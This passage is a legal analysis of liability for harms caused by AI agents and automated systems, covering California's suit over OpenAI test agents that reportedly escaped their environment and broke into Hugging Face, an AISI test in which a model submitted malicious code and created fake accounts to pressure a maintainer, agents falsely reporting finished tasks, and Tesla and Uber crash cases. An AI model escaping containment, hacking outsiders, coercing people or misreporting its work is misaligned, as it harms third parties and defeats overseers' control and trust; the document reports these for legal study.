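State officials had begun investigating OpenAI well before California sued. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. On September 28, as part of a suit Florida had filed in June, the state's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. California served its own subpoena on September 30 and alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

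California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the other alleged targets include the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

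The state avoids much of LASST's difficulty by not relying on section 502. Its public nuisance claim alleges interference with rights that a community shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability against companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies knew the paint was hazardous, but not that they knew which children it would poison. If a court took the same approach to OpenAI, the state could rely on the company's general knowledge that its agents were dangerous and had escaped before.

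The nuisance claim has other weaknesses. The nuisance must harm or endanger a considerable number of people, and a break-in at one company might not qualify. The allegation of more than 80 incidents therefore matters to this claim as well as to foreseeability. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, but the July attack is already over, so the state will have to show that OpenAI's testing still endangers the public. OpenAI says it has since started building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring.

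California's other claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. To win, the state would have to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that anyone could have foreseen the attack. If OpenAI said that it monitored its tests constantly and it did not, the statement was misleading even if no agent had misbehaved. This may be the state's safest claim, though much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because a court may dismiss a general promise to take safety seriously as too vague to mislead anyone.

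The state seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements as violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted individual communications as violations.

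OpenAI has publicly objected to being singled out, but its formal answer was not due before December 16, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. The state's allegations remain unproven.

### Did OpenAI have to foresee the flaw?

OpenAI's best argument is probably that the agents got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about, much as the operators of the *Wagon Mound* did not know that their oil could burn on water. But OpenAI's position is closer to that of the Post Office workers in *Hughes*, because it was unaware only of the particular route. It built a sealed environment because agents might otherwise reach the internet, whereas the ship's operators did not expect a fire at all.

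The purpose of the test further weakens OpenAI's argument. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break through computer defenses, so it had to consider that they might break through its own, even if it expected them to attack only their assigned targets.

The risk standard leads to the same result. If running the test was careless, it was because agents with hacking skills and fewer safeguards might get out and hack somebody, which is what happened. OpenAI would have a much better argument if the harm had been of a different kind, such as a flood in the office downstairs because the agents used so much computing power that a cooling pipe burst.

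English law offers a close human parallel. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders working on an island in an English harbor slipped away at night while their supervisors slept, took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the young men chose their own actions. Damage to nearby boats was a very likely result of letting them escape from an island.

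One of the judges, Lord Diplock, would have limited this duty to people with property near the place of escape. On the internet every computer is about equally near, so a court would need some other limit, which could be whether the agents' task made the target attractive. Hugging Face would probably qualify, because it hosts AI models and datasets, and agents looking for help with an AI test would have reason to search there.

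How foreseeable the attack was depends on the description.

| Description of the harm | Foreseeable before the attack? |
|---|---|
| An AI system does something its developer does not want | Yes, but this is too vague to suggest any precaution |
| AI agents in a hacking test get out and break into an outsider's computers | Probably, because agents had already reached the internet and taken over an internal service |
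| The agents break into Hugging Face | Less clearly. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI may not have noticed then |
| About 700 agents coordinate an attack through a previously unknown flaw | No, but courts do not normally require this much detail |

The second description seems right for a negligence case. It is specific enough for a company to act on, such as by strengthening the barriers around the test and watching for outside connections. It also does not give the company a better defense because its agents are unusually inventive.

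Foreseeability alone would not make OpenAI negligent, since a plaintiff must also show that a reasonable precaution was missing. One candidate is the guardrails OpenAI uses for its released products, which would have detected the incident as unsafe, according to the company's report. OpenAI could reply that such guardrails would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. Software that stops a model from hacking would do so, but an alarm that sounds when an agent contacts an outsider's computers need not affect the score. The alarm would have to be automatic because, according to LASST's complaint, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several in under 13 hours.

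California's evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a company's later improvements to prove that it was careless. They probably do not exclude OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May, June and early July, which is much more damaging evidence.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Another AI agent attacked outsiders in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

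Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. This agent therefore did not need to escape. The fake accounts may have been surprising, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But an attack on an outsider was easier to foresee than in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had at least tried to put a barrier between its agent and the internet.

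When the Institute later replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful, so a tester who had only interviewed it might have formed much too favorable an opinion of it. The replay also suggests that a clearer warning would not have prevented the attack, so a plaintiff would do better to criticize the open internet connection.

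Replays of this kind also weaken the claim that an agent's behavior is unforeseeable. A tester can't predict what an agent will do on its next attempt, but can run the same scenario many times and measure how often it attacks. A company deciding whether to connect an agent to the internet can use that rate to estimate the risk and choose its precautions, even without the guarantee against error that Matthias wanted.

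Because no harm resulted, the maintainer would probably have no negligence claim. If the malicious code had reached the project's users and damaged their computers, a court would have had to decide what the Institute and Anthropic should each have expected.

### Do a developer's own warnings count against it?

California says in its complaint that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings help show that the harm was foreseeable only if they describe the same kind of harm. A warning that criminals could use AI to hack a bank is weak evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen agents hacking a company without anyone asking them to. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed is a closer match because it covers loss of control as well as misuse.

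OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that misaligned behavior can lead to cybersecurity incidents and to outcomes that developers "may not have anticipated". That may be true of some outcomes, but by July OpenAI had internal records of agents leaving their test environment. These records are stronger evidence of foreseeability than any general warning, because they concern the same company, similar tests and the same means of communication between agents.

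Companies might stop publishing warnings if courts use them as evidence. Silence could help a company under a statute like section 502, where the plaintiff must prove what the company actually knew. It would help less in a negligence case, where the test is what a reasonable developer would have known, because a plaintiff can prove that with other developers' research. This is a good reason to base liability for such accidents on reasonable care rather than on knowledge.

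Even when an accident was foreseeable, a plaintiff must identify a precaution whose benefits justified its burden. This requirement addresses a related fear that any accident will count as foreseeable because AI companies have warned about so many dangers, including human extinction. A vague warning rarely helps a plaintiff identify such a precaution, but after the June 27 alarm, an obvious one was to stop the test until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

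Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Those disclosures came too late to show what OpenAI should have expected in early July, but they will make it very hard for any developer to claim surprise if a similar test goes wrong now.

### The July attack under each rule

The results below assume that OpenAI's account of the facts is accurate.

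| Rule | What the company must have foreseen or known | Likely result for the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | The behavior itself, or nobody is to blame | Weak, because staff had seen earlier escapes |
| Disparate impact | Nothing | Does not apply, because no protected group did worse than another |
| Negligence | That agents might break into outsiders' computers | Probably foreseeable, leaving disputes about precautions and financial losses |
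| Product liability | Usually nothing, except for failure to warn | Poor fit, because OpenAI was running the agents itself |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | That the activity is highly dangerous even with care | Doubtful without physical harm |
| Vicarious liability | Nothing, if the agents' acts count as the company's | Possible, if a court treats AI agents like employees |
| Penal Code section 502 | That agents were accessing computers without permission | Hard to prove, even without the autonomy defense |
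| Public nuisance | Probably that its testing was hazardous | Depends on a continuing danger to many people |
| Deception under the Unfair Competition Law | Nothing about the attack | Depends on what OpenAI told the public |
| EU AI Act | Foreseeable risks, where the Act applies | Mostly outside the Act, because of its exclusion for testing |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing about this attack | Depends on OpenAI's published safety plan and whether the agents deceived its monitoring |

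## Who in the chain should pay, and whether victims can prove their case

OpenAI both built and ran the agents in the July attack, but most AI systems involve more parties. When one of these systems injures an outsider, the person using it may have been careless, the company that deployed it may have skipped a check, and the developer may have left out a safeguard. A victim who proves all of this can still go unpaid if the party that owes the money is bankrupt.

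### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed, but she was looking down. Police said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was reading work messages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023).

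The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide liability, found fault with both. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. At 45 mph, a car covers about 370 feet in that time, which is more than it needs to stop. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency stops to the safety driver. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and failure to guard against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, as contributing factors.

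*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

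Vasquez fits this description only partly. The operators at Three Mile Island were watching their instruments and were misled by them, whereas she could have seen Herzberg by looking up. But Uber had decided that one person's attention would be the only protection against a fatal mistake. Uber's records of its other safety drivers would help divide the blame. If most of them also looked at their phones, Uber had created a job that people could not do reliably, but if hardly any did, more of the fault was Vasquez's.

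Criminal law is badly suited to dividing responsibility this way, because it convicts or acquits each defendant separately and does not assign percentages. Uber paid Herzberg's husband and daughter under a settlement reached within two weeks of the crash, while its employee got a criminal record.

### Tesla's 33%

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

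In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury valued the losses at about $129 million. Under Florida law, each party pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42 million of that, and the plaintiffs could not collect the rest of McGee's share from Tesla. McGee had already settled for an undisclosed sum. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

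The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

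McGee's admission doesn't clear Tesla, because an accident can have two necessary causes. Tesla's point about the accelerator is stronger. It weakens the claim about braking, since a car that overrules its driver creates its own dangers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for threats that aren't there and get hit from behind. But blocking Autopilot on that road would not have required the car to overrule anyone. The dispute over that claim is whether McGee would have reached for his phone with Autopilot off. Data on how often the same drivers look away with the system on and off would be better evidence than guesses about McGee from either side's experts.

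McGee's share of the fault could reduce Tesla's punitive damages as well as its share of the compensation. Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it actually owes, which would make the cap about $127 million. If a court instead tripled the full $129 million loss, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive award would fit under it.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The case was still pending in August,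 according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, but most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, as Marquette Law School points out. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing, however defective the car was. The same rule could affect someone who gives an AI agent a careless instruction and suffers the loss.

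### One loss and three parties

Suppose a landlord (the user) asks a property-management company's AI agent to cut a building's heating bill. The company is the deployer, and a separate developer built the agent. The agent turns off the heating during a frost. A pipe bursts and does $1 million of damage to the shop next door.

A jury finds the landlord 10% at fault for an unclear request, the management company 60% for letting the agent turn the heating off completely, and the developer 30% for failing to make the agent ask first. The management company is insolvent and can pay only $100,000.

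Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the whole loss from any of them, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. Some states also divide an insolvent party's unpaid share among the remaining defendants according to their fault.

| | Share of fault | Pays under proportionate liability | Pays under joint and several liability, if the shop collects from the developer | Pays if the court also divides the unpaid share |
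|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $225,000 |
| Management company | 60% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer | 30% | $300,000 | $800,000 | $675,000 |
| **Shop recovers** | | **$500,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$1,000,000** |

The total loss is the same in each column, but the rules differ in who bears the $500,000 that the management company cannot pay. Proportionate liability leaves it with the shop, which did nothing wrong. Joint and several liability puts most of it on the developer, which may end up paying for the mistakes of every small company that uses its agents. The developer can object that this is out of proportion to its fault, but it chose its customer and could have required that customer to carry insurance, whereas the shop had no say.

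Under California's compromise, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as repairs and medical bills, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain or grief. The shop could therefore collect in full there. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* probably could not have, because their compensation, according to Tesla, was purely noneconomic.

### Sorting cases by who planned what

Juries get little guidance on how to choose the percentages. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is about how developers should build agents, but Yao also proposes allocating fault based on how the person and the AI system were working together when the harmful step occurred.

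| Type of interaction | Example | Where fault should fall |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls each step and uses the AI as a tool | Someone edits text with an AI program | Ordinary rules on product defects and warnings apply |
| The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the method | The landlord asks for a lower heating bill | Mainly on the developer or deployer, if it let the agent take risky steps without confirmation |
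| The AI advises and the person acts | In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | On the person if the program made its uncertainty clear, otherwise partly on the developer |
| The agent drifts to a goal that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm | On the developer, under strict product liability |

A court would classify each step using the agent's log, a timed record of its instructions, messages and actions. It would ask whether a person had set a goal and whether recorded steps connected that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the agent had permission for the harmful step, and whether it took a high-risk step without confirmation. One incident can include steps of several types. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code.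 Its operator had told it to find bugs and blog about its work, and had not reviewed the post. Yao treats the operator's instructions as a goal set by a person, and the attack as closer to drift.

Under the rule for drift, a victim of an agent's strangest behavior could always sue the developer, which avoids a problem with comparing agents to employees. The scheme is less useful for dividing fault between companies, because Yao often assigns it to "the developer or deployer", and the management company and the developer would be arguing about which of them that is. It can also be hard to tell a bad method from a new goal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on their test, so under Yao's rules this was an unauthorized method. If the log had shown only the break-in and no reason for it, the same act would have looked like drift. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet compared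 the scheme with what courts decide.

### Contracts move losses between companies

Companies often agree in advance who will pay. Under Anthropic's business terms that took effect in June 2025, neither side is liable for indirect losses such as lost profits or data, and total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*. ConductAtlas, which tracks such terms, found similar caps on 285 of 352 platforms.

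The customer must also indemnify Anthropic, or cover its losses, for certain claims that outsiders bring over the customer's use of the service, including claims about the customer's data or breaches of Anthropic's policies, as ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic* explains. For intellectual-property claims, Anthropic and the customer indemnify each other, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 similarly capped liability at 12 months' fees and required customers to cover outsiders' claims about the applications they built, while OpenAI covered claims that its services infringed intellectual property. Both developers thus accepted some of the risk of copyright suits but left much of the risk of an agent's conduct with the customer.

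Two more contract terms matter for AI agents. Under its *Commercial Terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for another company's features that a customer connects to Claude. What appear to be its consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning things Claude does on their behalf. Under a clause like that, a user who asked for a meeting and got a bill for a sponsorship would have trouble recovering the money from the developer, although consumer law may limit the clause's effect.

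None of these terms binds the shop in the example, because a contract cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The same goes for job applicants who sue a hiring-software vendor directly, as Derek Mobley did. The contract matters after the victim has won, when the defendants divide the damages among themselves.

Suppose the management company paid the developer $20,000 last year. If the company were solvent and paid the shop the full $1 million, it would want $300,000 back from the developer, but the cap might limit it to $20,000. If the developer paid first, it might demand the whole sum back from the company under the indemnity. But an insolvent company's indemnity is worth very little, so the developer can't use the contract to avoid the loss in the table.

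Courts will not enforce every cap on damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. This exception rarely applies to unintended harm. The outcome will usually depend on the exact wording of the clause and on whether the customer used the agent in a way the terms forbade, which the logs can show.

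### Insurers start to exclude AI

General liability insurance pays many of the claims that small businesses could not afford. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so a company could argue that they covered harm caused by it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover when generative AI causes bodily injury, property damage, or harms such as defamation. A narrower one leaves injury and property damage covered.

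Insurers have good reason to worry that one flaw in a widely used model could cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw affects them all, it may see no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a single year, costing $1 billion. The average cost is the same in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year.

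Other insurers are selling the cover separately. Yao points to HSB, part of Munich Re, which introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to audits against its own safety standard. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that request confirmation before risky steps and keep good logs. The discount would give small deployers a reason to choose safer agents, even if they could not judge the agents' safety on their own. But insurers have little claims history for setting the discount, and a company with full cover has less reason to be careful.

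The shop might be unable to collect damages if the management company's policy contained the broad exclusion. The insurer would say that the damage arose from a generative AI model's decision to turn off the heating. The company might answer that an ordinary thermostat had failed to keep the pipes above freezing, as it should have done regardless of what the agent ordered. A technical record showing which component failed could decide whether the insurer had to pay.

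### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI, whose chatbot was at the center of the *Garcia* case, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. In early December, the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. A court still has to approve the sale.

Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against the company and makes its creditors share what is left. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the case are usually paid first, while people with injury claims are grouped with the ordinary creditors. Suppose $24 million remained for ordinary creditors whose claims totaled $240 million. A family with a $6 million claim would receive $600,000, however strong its evidence. The family would learn more about its prospects from the court's list of claims and any insurance policies than from further proof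 of a defect.

An AI product can keep running under a new owner who isn't liable for the harm it has already caused. Character.AI says its service will keep running, and bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take a company's assets free of most earlier claims. The buyer would be responsible for any harm it causes after the sale, but people hurt before then may have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds.

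Victims may also sue other defendants, as Megan Garcia did when she sued Google and Character.AI's founders along with the company. A bankruptcy usually does not pause claims against solvent co-defendants. Whether those defendants must cover the bankrupt company's share depends on whether liability is joint or proportionate. Proportionate liability works reasonably well when everyone can pay, but it is hardest on victims when the company most at fault is a startup with no insurance. Yao accepts that allocating fault does nothing for such a victim and that mandatory insurance or a compensation fund would work better. Most American states already require drivers to carry insurance for much the same reason.

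### The missing Tesla data

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* nearly went to trial without their best evidence. Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. A Tesla technician had told the police investigator that the data was corrupted. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its servers.

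The plaintiffs recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. In October 2024 he found the data within minutes. Tesla then located the data on its own servers.

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path straight through the SUV. Both sides cited this as evidence. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, while the plaintiffs said that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds, so a warning then would probably have come too late for a man reaching for his phone. An attentive driver could have seen the stop sign well before that. The data therefore supports blaming McGee. It also supports the claim that Autopilot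 should not have been available on that road, more than it supports the claim that the car should have warned him.

Tesla said it had been "clumsy" and had not hidden anything. Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she made Tesla reimburse the cost of retrieving the data. Intent mattered even though the case was about unintended harm, because when electronic evidence is permanently lost, federal courts may tell a jury to presume it was unfavorable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that carelessly deletes its logs may therefore be better off than one that keeps them.

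Yao would change this by treating missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and by letting courts shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. That seems fairer to victims, since a developer decides what its agent records long before anybody sues. The proposal also resembles the EU's new rule that presumes a defect when a company refuses to disclose evidence. Unlike New York's regulator in the Apple Card case, most victims cannot demand such records before they sue.

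### Several agents and incomplete logs

The evidence gets harder to assemble when agents from different companies deal with each other. In the heating example, each important record may be in a different place.

| Point in dispute | Most useful record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the landlord ask for something risky? | The original request and any replies | Management company |
| Could the agent turn the heating off completely? | Permission settings and their change history | Management company |
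| Did the developer know that its agents ignored frost? | Test results and earlier incident reports | Developer |
| Did another company's agent suggest the step? | Messages between the agents | Both companies |
| Did the heating really go off, and when? | The boiler's own data | Maker of the heating controls |

The boiler's data matters because an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and control of a computer. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the computer's records showed it had not. One said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. But even one such case is a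 reason to check an agent's log against records the agent did not write.

This is also a problem for Yao's scheme, which relies on logged steps to connect a goal with a harm. A false entry could make drift look like a method for reaching the user's goal, or make such a method look like drift. The tamper-evident logs Yao calls for would stop a company from rewriting the record afterwards, but they would not correct an entry that was false when the agent made it.

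Shapira and colleagues also found that agents obeyed people who were not their owners and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. If the management company's agent turned off the heating because a power supplier's agent had told it to, either company's log could be misleading on its own. Investigators would need both logs, with accurate times and some way to confirm which agent sent each message. The management company might still be at fault for letting its agent take orders from outsiders.

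Sometimes the records will not show who caused the harm. A simple version of this problem arose in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could show that the shot was not his. A court could do the same if two companies' agents both sent a dangerous command to the boiler and nobody could tell which command it had carried out. The shop would still have to prove that each company had been careless and bring both into the case. That may be possible with two companies but would be much harder with 20, especially if some of them kept no logs.
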